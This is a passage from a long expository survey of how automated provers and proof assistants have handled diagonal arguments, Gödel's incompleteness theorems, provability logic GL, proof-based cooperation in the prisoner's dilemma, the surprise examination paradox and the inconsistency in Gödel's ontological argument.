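K is therefore AAA, and the combinator B(WW)(BW(BBB)) produces it from x. Wos and McCune then constructed an infinite family of fixed-point combinators from B and W, no two of which are equal.

The expression AAA begins by applying A to itself, much as Gödel's construction puts a formula's code number into that formula. The search did this without being instructed to, but it used a language where any expression can be applied to any other, including itself, and where W does the copying. Arithmetic has neither feature, so Gödel had to build an equivalent out of addition and multiplication before he could apply anything to itself.

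### A recipe taken from finished proofs

TPS had no concept of a diagonal argument, so it could not use its success with Cantor's theorem on anything else. Lassaad Cheikhrouhou, at Saarland University in Germany, wanted a program that could. Cheikhrouhou (1996), in *The Mechanization of the Diagonalization Proof Strategy*, examined several well-known diagonal proofs, including the one that no program can decide which programs halt, and extracted a common strategy:

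1. Find an indexing relation, which gives every object in some collection an index. In Cantor's theorem, this is the supposed function f from the members of a set m to all its subsets.
2. Construct a diagonal element D that belongs to the collection but differs from the object with index i at i itself, where i is D's own index.
3. Derive the contradiction by asking whether i belongs to f(i).

The strategy is meant for proof planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of large steps and fills in the individual inferences afterwards. Cheikhrouhou (1997), in *Planning Diagonalization Proofs*, explains how the planner would carry out the second step. It leaves D unknown at first and collects requirements. For Cantor's theorem there are two:

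- D must be a subset of m. The largest set that meets this requirement is m itself.
- D must contain i exactly when i is not in f(i). This suggests the set of all x that are not in f(x).

A procedure that W. W. Bledsoe devised in the 1970s then takes the intersection of the two sets, which is the set of all x in m that are not in f(x). In proofs about programs, D can instead be an if-then-else instruction.

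This strategy gives the planner a recipe for making diagonal arguments rather than leaving it to discover one. It specifies from the start that the planner needs an object that disagrees with every item on a list, and where the object should disagree. Cheikhrouhou extracted the strategy by hand, doing roughly what Asvin G.'s automated refactoring would do, and as of the 1997 report had also applied it only by hand. Cheikhrouhou and Siekmann (1998) presented *Planning Diagonalization Proofs* at an AI conference in Bulgaria.

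### Nine hours for Gödel's theorem

In 1993 Kurt Ammon reported in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that a program named SHUNYATA had proved Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in nine hours. Most of SHUNYATA consists of rules for ordinary logical steps, but it also has an unusual "composition heuristic" that builds new formulas from given pieces. In *The composition heuristic* (1997), Ammon credits this heuristic with producing the central "ideas" of proofs, including the undecidable formula in Gödel's proof, which people ordinarily construct by Cantor's diagonal method. Because the program's rules did not contain that method, Ammon thought it fair to say that SHUNYATA had "implicitly rediscovered" it.

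Brüning, Thielscher and Bibel, three computer scientists in Darmstadt, disagreed. In *Letter to the Editor* (1993), they reported repeating the experiment with SETHEO, a general prover for first-order logic. They gave it the same three definitions and five lemmas about consistency, provability and code numbers that Ammon had given SHUNYATA. SETHEO found the proof in less than 15 minutes on a desktop workstation.

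The comparison is not quite even, because Brüning and colleagues also included the undecidable formula in SETHEO's input, whereas SHUNYATA had to guess it. SHUNYATA failed three times before finding the right formula, so they multiplied SETHEO's time by four to compensate, which gave about an hour. The adjustment is rough, but the result still shows that the logical part of the proof did not require a program with special methods.

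They were more troubled by the word "rediscovered". The instructions for composing formulas were simple but so restrictive that they forced the formula to contain a particular predefined predicate, which relates the code of a formula to the codes of its proofs. SHUNYATA only had to negate this predicate and add the right quantifiers. In their view, the intellectual achievement in Gödel's proof lies in the definitions and lemmas that Ammon supplied.

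I think the number of attempts supports them.

A search that succeeds on its fourth guess had few candidates to choose from. A single predicate can also contain much of the argument. In a textbook by Stephen Kleene, which Ammon cites, A(a, b) holds if a is the code of a formula and b is the code of a proof of the sentence that results from putting a into that formula. Let p be the code of the formula "no b satisfies A(a, b)". Putting p in place of a gives Gödel's sentence. The predicate already includes the self-application, so a program that starts from it only has to find the negation and the quantifier. TPS, by contrast, started with G(x)(y) for any x and y, and had to put the same variable in both places.

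### Proofs that start from the diagonal lemma

Other researchers did not ask their programs to find the self-referential sentence. Quaife (1988), in *Automated Proofs of Löb's Theorem and Gödel's Two Incompleteness Theorems*, had already obtained all three results with a general-purpose prover. Proofs at this level of abstraction replace the arithmetic with the conditions D1 to D3 and whatever sentence the diagonal lemma supplies.

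Löb's theorem shows how much work remains. Suppose that F ⊢ □A → A. The goal is to show that F ⊢ A. Apply the diagonal lemma to "if x is provable, then A", which gives a sentence L such that F ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A). The rest is as follows:

1. F proves L → (□L → A), so by D1 and D2 it proves □L → (□□L → □A).
2. By D3 it proves □L → □□L, and therefore □L → □A.
3. Combined with the original supposition, this gives F ⊢ □L → A.
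4. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so F ⊢ L.
5. By D1, F ⊢ □L. From step 3 it follows that F ⊢ A.

Once L is available, a search can complete the proof by applying known rules to formulas that are already present. Choosing which formula to apply the lemma to is harder, because the choice can't be read off from D1, D2 or D3.

The program AProS was designed to produce proofs that a person would recognize. In 2005, Sieg and Field's *Automated search for Gödel's proofs* described how it finds proofs of the incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem in natural deduction, a style of formal proof close to ordinary reasoning. AProS was given the diagonal lemma as an axiom, along with the derivability conditions and the representability conditions, which guarantee that the object theory can express notions such as "is a proof of". It works from the goal and brings in definitions and lemmas when they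 are relevant. With two simple facts from algebra, the same general heuristics also lead it to a proof that √2 is irrational, which suggests that Sieg and Field did not merely tailor them to Gödel's theorems.

Some of the heuristics are specific to metamathematics, though. They let AProS move between the object theory and the metatheory, for instance from the fact that F proves A to a fact about what F proves about A. Hofstadter had this kind of jump in mind. AProS makes it easily, but only because Sieg and Field gave it heuristics for when to do so.

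They thought later work should prove what they had assumed. *Deepening the Automated Search for Gödel's Proofs* (2014) addresses the representability conditions. It describes the syntax of formulas as binary trees, encodes the trees in a set theory developed by Ernst Zermelo, and uses induction to show that the theory can represent the required notions. The project aimed to verify these facts formally. The next step would have been to have a program find the proofs.

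### From the liar to the theorem

Other programs tried to capture the source of the idea. In *Analogico-Deductive Generation of Gödel's First Incompleteness Theorem from the Liar Paradox* (2013), Licato, Govindarajulu and colleagues presented a system that combines analogy with deduction. They point out that Gödel himself recognized and used the similarity between the liar paradox and his theorem. Their system takes a description of the paradox as input and produces a complete proof that Peano arithmetic is incomplete. The liar sentence leads to the diagonal lemma, and the theorem then follows quickly.

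This is closer to the historical discovery than a derivation from ready-made axioms is. But the system also received what Licato and colleagues call a "suspicion" that the paradox could somehow help. People had already chosen the right thing to compare with the incompleteness of arithmetic.

Licato later worked on MATR, a framework in which many small programs, or "codelets", each propose additions to a shared proof. In *Towards Concise, Machine-discovered Proofs of Gödel's Two Incompleteness Theorems*, Malaby, Dragun and Licato (2020) describe how much help it needed. They started from a proof sketch and wrote two setup codelets. To prevent a combinatorial explosion, these placed several intermediate formulas and the outlines of three subproofs in the workspace before the search began. MATR then filled the gaps in four rounds.

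An experiment with D1 shows how easily such a search can fail. Without D1 among the general axioms, the prover needed 97 clauses for one part of the proof, which derives PA's consistency in the metatheory from the formula that expresses it. When Malaby and colleagues added D1, the prover found nothing within their limit of 2,000 clauses. D1 is a true and necessary premise, but it applies to its own results. From a proof of A it yields □A, then □□A, and so on without end. A codelet that uses D1 only in reverse solved the problem. If the goal is to show that F proves □A, the codelet proposes showing that F proves A.

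MATR once surprised its designers by finding a shorter proof than the one they had sketched. It reused part of the argument for the first theorem in proving the second, which bypassed three of the formulas they had supplied. The improvement to the human plan was small, but nobody had told the program to look for it.

### Checking proofs instead of finding them

People have also used programs to verify Gödel's theorems in full detail, including the arithmetic. In these projects, people devised the proofs, and the programs checked them and gave some automatic help with routine steps. The projects are evidence that the reasoning can be carried out in a formal system, and they give some idea of which parts of the proof take the most work.

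Sieg, Lindstrom and Lindstrom described an early university course at Stanford in which a computer checked Gödel's arguments within a simplified theory made for the purpose. Saitou and Noguchi trace the line of machine-checked proofs to Natarajan Shankar's 1986 work on the first incompleteness theorem. Russell O'Connor followed in 2005 with a version that covers even infinite extensions of the formal system.

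The second theorem took much longer to check. Gödel had only outlined its proof. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays later supplied the details, but textbooks tend to leave them out. George Boolos calls his own version "incomplete" and "irremediably messy". In *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Paulson (2014) apparently gave the first machine-checked proof, using Isabelle. He replaced arithmetic with a theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite sets. Such sets can represent formulas directly, so he didn't need prime factorization or even multiplication.

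Paulson explains the difficulty by distinguishing three ways to prove a statement A. One can prove it informally, prove it inside a formal system, or prove inside the system that A has a proof. Each takes vastly more effort than the one before. Even the elementary properties of subsets took over 200 lines when he proved them inside the system. He considers the extra work mechanical and bureaucratic, with no real increase in intrinsic complexity. But it did uncover a significant gap in Stanisław Świerczkowski's detailed human proof, which he was following. Paulson closed the gap by a different method.

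According to Saitou and Noguchi, the earlier projects were either abstract or not carried out wholly within arithmetic. O'Connor, for example, assumed some of the facts needed for the second theorem. Saitou and Noguchi's Lean proofs cover both theorems within arithmetic. They finished these proofs by September 2024 without AI-generated code, although AI helped with some later results.

The Lean formalization avoids much of the tedious work of writing out formal proofs by reasoning about models, the structures in which a system's axioms hold. Gödel's earlier completeness theorem guarantees that any statement true in every model of the axioms has a proof, so nobody has to write that proof out. Otherwise, the formalization would have required constructing proofs in a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean.

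Their argument for the first theorem is also a particularly direct use of the diagonal. Let D be the set of codes of formulas φ for which F proves ¬φ(⌜φ⌝), that is, the formulas that F refutes of their own codes. A program can list the members of D, and if F is 1-consistent, some formula R(x) is provable in F for exactly those members. Now apply R to its own code:

1. F proves R(⌜R⌝) if and only if the code of R is in D.
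2. By the definition of D, this is the case if and only if F proves ¬R(⌜R⌝).
3. F is consistent, so it cannot prove both. It therefore proves neither.

Saitou and Noguchi separate the abstract argument for the second theorem from its application to arithmetic. The abstract argument assumes only a predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions and a way of constructing self-referential sentences, and it takes a few symbolic manipulations. Quaife's prover and AProS could find this part. Saitou and Noguchi write that the main obstacle is usually defining formulas, proofs and provability inside arithmetic and establishing their properties there.

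### Which part of Gödel's work the programs did

Programs did well at proving the theorems once they had the construction. Even the general-purpose provers of the 1980s and 1990s could complete the proofs when given the derivability conditions and a suitable sentence. Some programs received much more guidance than others, and MATR's designers laid out much of the proof for it. People wrote the proofs that ordinary arithmetic meets the derivability conditions, using proof assistants.

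Gödel's construction combines two inventions, the diagonal and the coding of formulas and proofs as numbers. TPS found the diagonal for Cantor's theorem by solving an equation, but all the programs that proved Gödel's theorems relied on people for the coding.

A search like the one in TPS could plausibly have found the diagonal step in Gödel's proof too, if someone had given it the relation P, where P(n)(m) means that F proves the formula with code n when m replaces its variable. Replacing G with P in TPS's equation gives λw. ¬P(w)(w), the set of codes of formulas that F does not prove of their own codes. If k is the code of a formula that expresses this condition, substituting k for the formula's variable gives a Gödel sentence.

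These results support the search proposal more than Brüning and colleagues' criticism of SHUNYATA might suggest, because a fairly small search can find the step that looks most like a flash of insight. But they also support the emphasis on concepts, since defining P was a large part of Gödel's achievement and none of these searches came close to defining it.

The programs had little chance to find the diagonal argument themselves, because in every case people supplied the statement to be proved and a language in which to prove it. The machines also had very little computing power by current standards. A stricter test would give a program the axioms of Peano arithmetic and ask whether they prove or refute every arithmetical sentence, without mentioning codes, provability or the liar paradox. The results from these programs don't show how well a much larger search would do.

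| Program or project | What people supplied | What it found | Cost or further help |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPS | Cantor's theorem in type theory, higher-order unification | The diagonal set and the proof | 32 seconds |
| Wos and McCune's searches | Rules for the combinators, the fixed-point equation | Self-applying expressions | The kernel method to organize the search |
| Cheikhrouhou's strategy | A three-step recipe for diagonal proofs | The diagonal element in each case | Steps carried out by hand |
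| Quaife's proofs | An abstract version of provability | Löb's theorem and both incompleteness theorems | A general-purpose prover |
| SHUNYATA | Three definitions, five lemmas, the main predicate | The undecidable formula and the proof | 9 hours, with three failed guesses |
| SETHEO | The same, plus the undecidable formula | The proof | Under 15 minutes, or about an hour after adjustment |
| AProS | Diagonal lemma, representability and derivability conditions | Löb's theorem and both incompleteness theorems | Heuristics for moving between theories |
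| Licato and colleagues' system | The liar paradox and the suspicion that it was relevant | The first incompleteness theorem | Analogy combined with deduction |
| MATR | Derivability conditions, intermediate formulas, outlines of subproofs | The missing steps and a shortcut | Four rounds |

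## How questions about provability become a search that always ends

When a prover such as SETHEO fails to find a proof, the failure usually doesn't show that none exists, because a longer search might have found one. But for a large class of questions about provability, many of them self-referential, a program can always stop with a correct yes or no. This class includes the second incompleteness theorem, Löb's theorem and Henkin's 1952 question. Programs can settle these questions because logicians found a small language that expresses them and leaves out nearly everything else about arithmetic.

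### The logic GL

The language has letters p, q and so on that stand for sentences, the falsehood ⊥, the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", and a box □ that means "PA proves that". In the derivability conditions the box was only an abbreviation. In the logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, it is a symbol with its own axioms. GL consists of ordinary propositional logic and three additions:

- the axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which is D2
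- the axiom □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem in a form that PA itself can prove
- the rule that if GL proves A, it also proves □A, which corresponds to D1

D3 follows from these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's axiom first appeared in this notation in a 1963 paper by Smiley that dealt with the logical basis of ethics and did not consider arithmetic.

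If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976.

> **Solovay's theorem.** GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained from it by replacing its letters with arithmetical sentences and □ with PA's provability predicate.

GL is therefore not missing any general principle about provability that its language can express. If GL does not prove a formula, there are sentences we can substitute for its letters so that PA does not prove the result. For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there is a sentence A for which PA does not prove "PA proves A or PA proves ¬A". PA then proves neither A nor ¬A, because if it proved either one, it could verify that proof and so prove the quoted statement. This gives another proof of the first incompleteness theorem.

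If GL does not prove a formula, Solovay's theorem guarantees that PA fails to prove at least one arithmetical translation of it, but PA may still prove others. For example, GL does not prove the bare letter p, yet PA proves many of the sentences that could replace it. A formula without letters has only one translation, so GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves that translation. Saitou and Noguchi finished checking Solovay's theorem in Lean in April 2025.

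### Searching for a counterexample

To find out whether GL proves a formula, a program can try to draw a diagram in which the formula is false. The diagram has finitely many "worlds", some of which come later than others, with no loops. Each world makes every letter true or false, and □A is true at a world if A is true at all later worlds. At a world with no later worlds, □A is true for every A, even ⊥. In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such diagram.

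Goré and Kelly, in *Automated Proof Search in Gödel-Löb Provability Logic*, describe a search of this kind, called a tableau procedure:

1. Write down the negation of the formula.
2. Break up the formulas on the list. "Neither A nor B" gives ¬A and ¬B. "A or B" splits the list into two branches, one with A and one with B.
3. Close any branch that contains both a formula and its negation.
4. When there is nothing left to break up, choose a formula ¬□A and start the list for a later world. Write ¬A and □A. For each □B on the old list, write both B and □B. Drop everything else and go back to step 2.

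The program treats an implication A → B as "not A, or B". If a branch contains several formulas of the form ¬□A, the program tries them one at a time, and the branch closes if any of them leads to a contradiction. If every branch closes, the formula is provable in GL.

Step 4 adds □A even though the old list contains ¬□A. The formula ¬□A means that A is false at some later world. Because the diagram is finite and has no loops, at least one such world has no world after it where A is false. The program can go straight to that world, where □A is true.

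The same □A guarantees that the search ends. Step 4 copies boxed formulas, so □A stays on the list from then on. If ¬□A appears again, it contradicts □A and the branch closes. Each boxed part of the original formula can therefore cause at most one move to a new world along any branch, and there are only finitely many boxed parts. Between moves, the program only breaks formulas into shorter ones.

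Löb's axiom and the second incompleteness theorem each need one move. In GL, the incompleteness theorem is written ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, which means "if PA is consistent, it does not prove that it is consistent".

| | Löb's axiom | Second incompleteness theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | □(□p → p) → □p | ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥ |
| List at the start | □(□p → p), ¬□p | □¬□⊥, ¬□⊥ |
| List for the later world | ¬p, □p, □p → p, □(□p → p) | ¬⊥, □⊥, ¬□⊥, □¬□⊥ |
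| Contradiction | □p → p splits into ¬□p, which contradicts □p, and p, which contradicts ¬p | ¬□⊥ contradicts □⊥ |

The search also ends when the answer is no. To test □p → p, the program writes down □p and ¬p. It has nothing to break up and no formula of the form ¬□A, so it stops. The list describes a diagram with a single world, where p is false and □p is true because no world comes after it. GL therefore doesn't prove □p → p, which says that whatever PA proves is true. Solovay's proof starts from diagrams like this one and uses self-reference to simulate them in arithmetic.

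Small decisions about the rules make a large difference in practice. Goré and Kelly's first program sometimes ran forever, which surprised them. They had rewritten every formula so that "not" applied only to letters, and had checked for contradictions only between letters, so the added box no longer closed branches as it should. Leaving the added formula unchanged and looking for contradictions between whole formulas helped.

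Maggesi and Perini Brogi had a similar experience with the proof assistant HOL Light, described in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022). Their simplest procedure turned each formula into a statement about all suitable finite diagrams and tried to prove that statement, but it failed even on Löb's axiom with ⊥ in place of A. They then switched to a better system of rules. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) explains that the resulting prover returns either a theorem or a diagram in which the formula is false.

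A search that always ends can still take very long. Deciding whether a formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other solvable within such memory. The time may grow exponentially. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for formulas with only one letter, while formulas without letters take only polynomial time.

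Maggesi and Perini Brogi's prover can use an exponential amount of memory, because a diagram it returns may be exponentially large. Lyon and Taher (2026) reduced memory use to the theoretical minimum in *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* by working on one branch at a time and returning only yes or no.

### Calculating self-reference away

Unlike the formulas so far, Gödel's sentence refers to itself as well as to provability, in the sense that PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that GL can remove self-reference of this kind.

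> **Fixed-point theorem.** Suppose every occurrence of p in the formula A(p) is inside a box. Then there is a formula D, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves D ↔ A(D). Any two formulas with this property are provably equivalent.

Algorithms can also find D. If p is the only letter, a small table is enough. Each world has a rank, the length of the longest chain of worlds after it. The last worlds have rank 0, and □A is true at a rank if A is true at all lower ranks. Because p occurs only inside boxes, its value at each rank depends only on its values at lower ranks, so one can fill in the table from rank 0 up.

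Take p ↔ ¬□p. At rank 0 there are no later worlds, so □p is true and p is false. At rank 1, p is false at a later world, so □p is false and p is true. The same holds at every higher rank. The formula ¬□⊥ is also false at rank 0 and true everywhere else, so the two are equivalent. Three other self-referential sentences work the same way:

| Informal reading | Equation | Values at ranks 0, 1, 2, 3, … | Equivalent to |
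|---|---|---|---|
| "I am unprovable" | p ↔ ¬□p | F, T, T, T, … | ¬□⊥, PA is consistent |
| "I am provable" | p ↔ □p | T, T, T, T, … | a plain truth |
| "I am refutable" | p ↔ □¬p | T, F, F, F, … | □⊥, PA is inconsistent |
| "I am not refutable" | p ↔ ¬□¬p | F, F, F, F, … | ⊥, a plain falsehood |

If all the values are T, PA proves the sentence, and if all of them are F, PA refutes it. If the values are mixed and PA is sound, PA neither proves nor refutes it, and the value that eventually repeats forever is the sentence's actual truth value. The lowest ranks represent situations in which PA is inconsistent, or proves that it is, or proves that it proves that it is, none of which holds if PA is sound.

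"I am provable" is provable, as Löb showed. "I am refutable" is false, but PA can't refute it. PA does refute "I am not refutable", even though it sounds the most modest of the four. Its negation is equivalent to the statement that the negation is provable, and by Löb's theorem PA proves every sentence that is equivalent to its own provability.

These calculations use the soundness of PA to get from what is provable to what is true. A further theorem of Solovay's, which Saitou and Noguchi also checked, does this for formulas with letters. A formula is true whatever sentences replace its letters if and only if GL proves that it follows from the assumptions □B → B, one for each boxed part □B of the formula. Each assumption means that B is true if PA proves it.

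For ¬□⊥, the added assumption is □⊥ → ⊥, and the formula follows immediately. The program then accepts that PA is consistent, and with it Gödel's sentence, though PA proves neither. Lucas thought no machine could take this step. The program can, but only because its designers supplied the assumption that PA is sound.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to a well-known game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the paper's version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

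If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to end the cooperation, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

A program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, no opponent can defect against FairBot while it cooperates. When two FairBots meet, it seems that they could just as well both defect, each for lack of a proof about the other. Let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does:

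A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

At rank 0 both boxes are true, so A and B are true. They are also true at rank 1 and every later rank, so PA proves that both cooperate. The calculation is the same as for "I am provable", and it works even if different people wrote the two programs in different programming languages. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this argument to show that two FairBots form an equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by entering a different program.

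FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates and could be exploited without penalty. PrudentBot avoids this by looking for two proofs. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and if PA together with Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The second proof needs Con(PA) when the opponent is FairBot, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Since DefectBot never cooperates, proving that no such proof exists would require proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do by the second incompleteness theorem.

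PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that this combination requires checking how the opponent treats a third program. Within their framework, any program that checks only how the opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Two of them wrote a program that calculates the outcome for any such pair. *A primer on provability logic*, a post on GreaterWrong, reports that the program was fast enough to verify the examples, even though GL is PSPACE-complete in general. The equations for a particular pair contain no letters, so they belong to the easy case. Barasz and colleagues admit that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and that real programs with limits on proof length might need impractically long computations. Critch proved a version of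 Löb's theorem for such limited searches.

### Quantifiers and truth

Letters in GL stand for whole sentences, so GL cannot express the difference between proving every instance of a statement and proving the general statement. For example, if PA is consistent, it proves for each number that the number does not code a proof of ⊥, but it does not prove the general statement, Con(PA).

Adding "for every x" and "for some x" to the language makes it possible to express this, but an answer is no longer guaranteed. In the 1980s Valery Vardanyan proved that no program can list all the principles of provability that hold in the richer language. It follows that no program can decide which formulas are among them, and that they have no complete axiom system. De Almeida Borges and Joosten (2021) note in *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* that this is true even if the language has only a single one-place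 predicate. They found a complete system for a much weaker language without negation.

The method cannot handle the liar for a different reason. In the liar's equation, p ↔ ¬p, p is outside any box, so the fixed-point theorem does not apply. The table fails at rank 0, where p would have to be both true and false. Reading the box as "it is true that" doesn't help, because that reading requires □A → A for every A, including □⊥ → ⊥, which states consistency. If that is added as an axiom, the rule for boxes and Löb's axiom give □⊥, and GL becomes inconsistent, like the reasoner who asserts her own consistency.

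(Solovay's method for deciding truth avoids this by using □B → B only as an assumption, to which the rule for boxes doesn't apply.)

### The surprise examination

A program that decides GL also needs somebody to translate the puzzle into its language, which can be harder than solving it. For example, a teacher announces a surprise examination on one of the five days of next week. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday night they would know. With Friday excluded, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that there can be no surprise examination, and are surprised when it takes place on Wednesday.

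Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, counted nearly a hundred papers on this puzzle, with no agreement even on how to formulate it. A natural first step is to replace "the students will not know the date in advance" with "the students cannot deduce the date in advance". We then have to specify what they may deduce it from. If they may use only the fact that there will be an examination during the week, they can exclude Friday but no other day. To exclude Thursday, they also have to use the statement that the date will be a surprise. The announcement therefore has to mean that nobody can deduce the date from the announcement itself.

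In 1964 Frederic Fitch used Gödel's methods to construct such a sentence. For a week of two days, let Q₁ and Q₂ mean that the examination takes place on day 1 and day 2. Fitch's announcement S is equivalent to the claim that exactly one of these is true:

- Q₁, and S → Q₁ is unprovable
- Q₂, and (S and not Q₁) → Q₂ is unprovable

The students' argument then becomes a proof:

1. Suppose S is true and Q₁ is false. Only the second alternative remains, so Q₂ is true. This proves (S and not Q₁) → Q₂.
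2. The second alternative requires that implication to be unprovable, so it is false. If S is true, the first alternative must hold, and with it Q₁. This proves S → Q₁.
3. The first alternative requires S → Q₁ to be unprovable, so it is false too. Therefore S is false.

On this translation, the announcement contradicts itself. Many people found that unsatisfying, since the teacher appears to have been right. Chow answers that the teacher never meant S. The students' argument works only if they read the announcement as S, but the exam on Wednesday confirms only that they were psychologically surprised.

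Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, object to the translation. A contradiction implies everything, so on Tuesday night the students can use S to prove that the examination is on Wednesday and also that it is on Thursday. Nobody would say they know the date. Kritchman and Raz propose that the students know the date only if they can prove it and cannot prove any other date.

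With this change, the argument already fails at Friday. On Thursday night the students can prove that the examination is on Friday. To exclude Friday, they must also show that they can't prove some other date, which amounts to showing that their assumptions, including the announcement, are consistent. They cannot prove this from those same assumptions, by the second incompleteness theorem. They can conclude only that if the assumptions are consistent, the examination is not on Friday, and this is too weak to exclude Thursday. So students who believe their assumptions are consistent can rule out Friday, but the examination may fall on any other day.

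Kritchman and Raz also used the students' reasoning in the opposite direction, to give a new proof of the second incompleteness theorem. A number counts as complex if every program that prints it is longer than L bits. There are too few short programs to print all the numbers up to a certain bound, so at least one of these numbers is complex. But if L is large enough, a consistent system cannot prove that any particular number is complex.

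Suppose there were exactly one complex number up to the bound. The system could identify it by elimination, giving a short program for each of the others. So if the system is consistent, there are at least two. A system that proved its own consistency could therefore prove that there are at least two, then by the same reasoning at least three, and eventually that there are more complex numbers up to the bound than there are numbers. Each increase in the count corresponds to crossing one more day off the week.

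Both versions of the announcement refer to themselves only inside claims about provability, so the fixed-point theorem applies to both, and a program could work out what follows from either. GL doesn't determine which version the teacher meant. Some philosophers prefer a third version, which uses knowledge instead of provability. GL can't analyze that version, because whatever people know is true, and GL doesn't guarantee that whatever is provable is true.

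## Programs that found contradictions, and the further step of resolving a paradox

Programs are good at finding a contradiction once somebody has written the assumptions in a formal language. With most paradoxes, someone must then decide what to reject. Nearly everyone who writes about the surprise examination agrees that some part of the students' reasoning must be rejected, but they disagree about which part.

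### What a prover does with Russell's paradox

A program can refute the claim that, for some set R, every x is a member of R exactly when x is not a member of itself. It does this the same way it refuted the barber claim, by substituting R for x. That gives "R ∈ R or R ∈ R" and "not R ∈ R or not R ∈ R", which simplify to R ∈ R and its negation. If the program combines the two statements before simplifying them, it gets another two-part statement, and it can go on like that forever without reaching a contradiction.

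Russell had to do more than this, because he had to find R himself. Frege's system supplied a set for every condition, so Russell had to choose the condition. That search is also short. In a language whose only relation is membership, the shortest condition on x is x ∈ x, and the next is its negation. A program that tried conditions in order of length would reach Russell's on its second attempt, although the derivation is longer in Frege's own notation. The first volume of Frege's work had been in print since 1893, so the contradiction went unnoticed for about eight years even though finding it required very little search.

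A contradiction is a theorem like any other, so a long enough search will find one if the axioms imply it, but failing to find one never proves that the axioms are consistent. Programs can sometimes prove consistency by finding a small finite model of the axioms. This works for many philosophical theories but can't work for arithmetic or standard set theory, which have only infinite models.

### Gödel's proof that God exists

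In the spring of 1970 Gödel asked the logician Dana Scott to preserve some papers in case he died. One of them sketched a proof of God's existence in the tradition of Anselm and Leibniz. According to *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025), Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar without permission and is still embarrassed about it. A manuscript of Gödel's version, dated 1970, later turned up among Gödel's papers.

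The argument has one undefined notion, that of a positive property. A being is God-like if it has every positive property, and Gödel wanted to show that such a being necessarily exists. Say that one property entails another if, necessarily, everything that has the first has the second. The manuscript then includes these assumptions and definitions:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
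- Whatever a positive property entails is positive.
- An essence of x is a property that entails every property x has.
- x has necessary existence if, for each essence of x, there necessarily is something that has it.
- Necessary existence is positive.

The flaw is in the definition of essence, which doesn't require x to have its own essence. Consider the property of being different from oneself:

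1. Nothing could have this property, so nothing could have it and lack some other property. It therefore entails every property.
2. By the definition, it is an essence of everything.
3. A thing with necessary existence would require something to be different from itself. So nothing can have necessary existence.
4. Necessary existence is then an empty property too, and it also entails every property.
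5. Since necessary existence is positive, being different from oneself is positive, and so is being identical to oneself. But these are each other's negations, and only one of them can be positive.

The theorem prover Leo-II found the contradiction in Gödel's ontological argument in 2013. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, report that they took a long time to understand and verify Leo-II's refutation. They had to reconstruct it in Isabelle before they could present it in a form non-specialists could read. The readable version depends on steps 1 and 2, which they named the "empty essence lemma".

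Leo-II found the empty property by what *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) calls "blind-guessing". The program has a rule for replacing a property variable with simple expressions, and one of those it tried was "is different from itself". Whereas TPS had found Cantor's diagonal set by solving an equation, Leo-II found its decisive property by trying something short that happened to work, without using any notion of what an essence ought to be.

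How much of this was new is disputed. The philosopher Robert Adams had already remarked that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions follow, though he did not call the axioms inconsistent. Chow (2022), in *Odifreddi*, a thread on a logicians' mailing list, says people already knew that the literal argument had a problem and how to fix it, but he credits the program's users with discovering how bad the problem was.

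Scott's version fixes the theory by adding that x must have its essence, so the empty property is no longer an essence of anything and step 2 fails. Scott added the clause because it seemed natural, unaware that it averted a contradiction that a program would find some forty years later. Gödel's own earlier notes also contain such a clause, so its omission in 1970 may have been a slip.

Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, confirms that the repaired assumptions are consistent by finding a model with one possible world containing one being, which is God-like. Nitpick found no model for a variant of the unrepaired axioms. That alone would not have proved those axioms inconsistent, but the Isabelle file that records the result, *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1poss*, also contains a proof of the contradiction.

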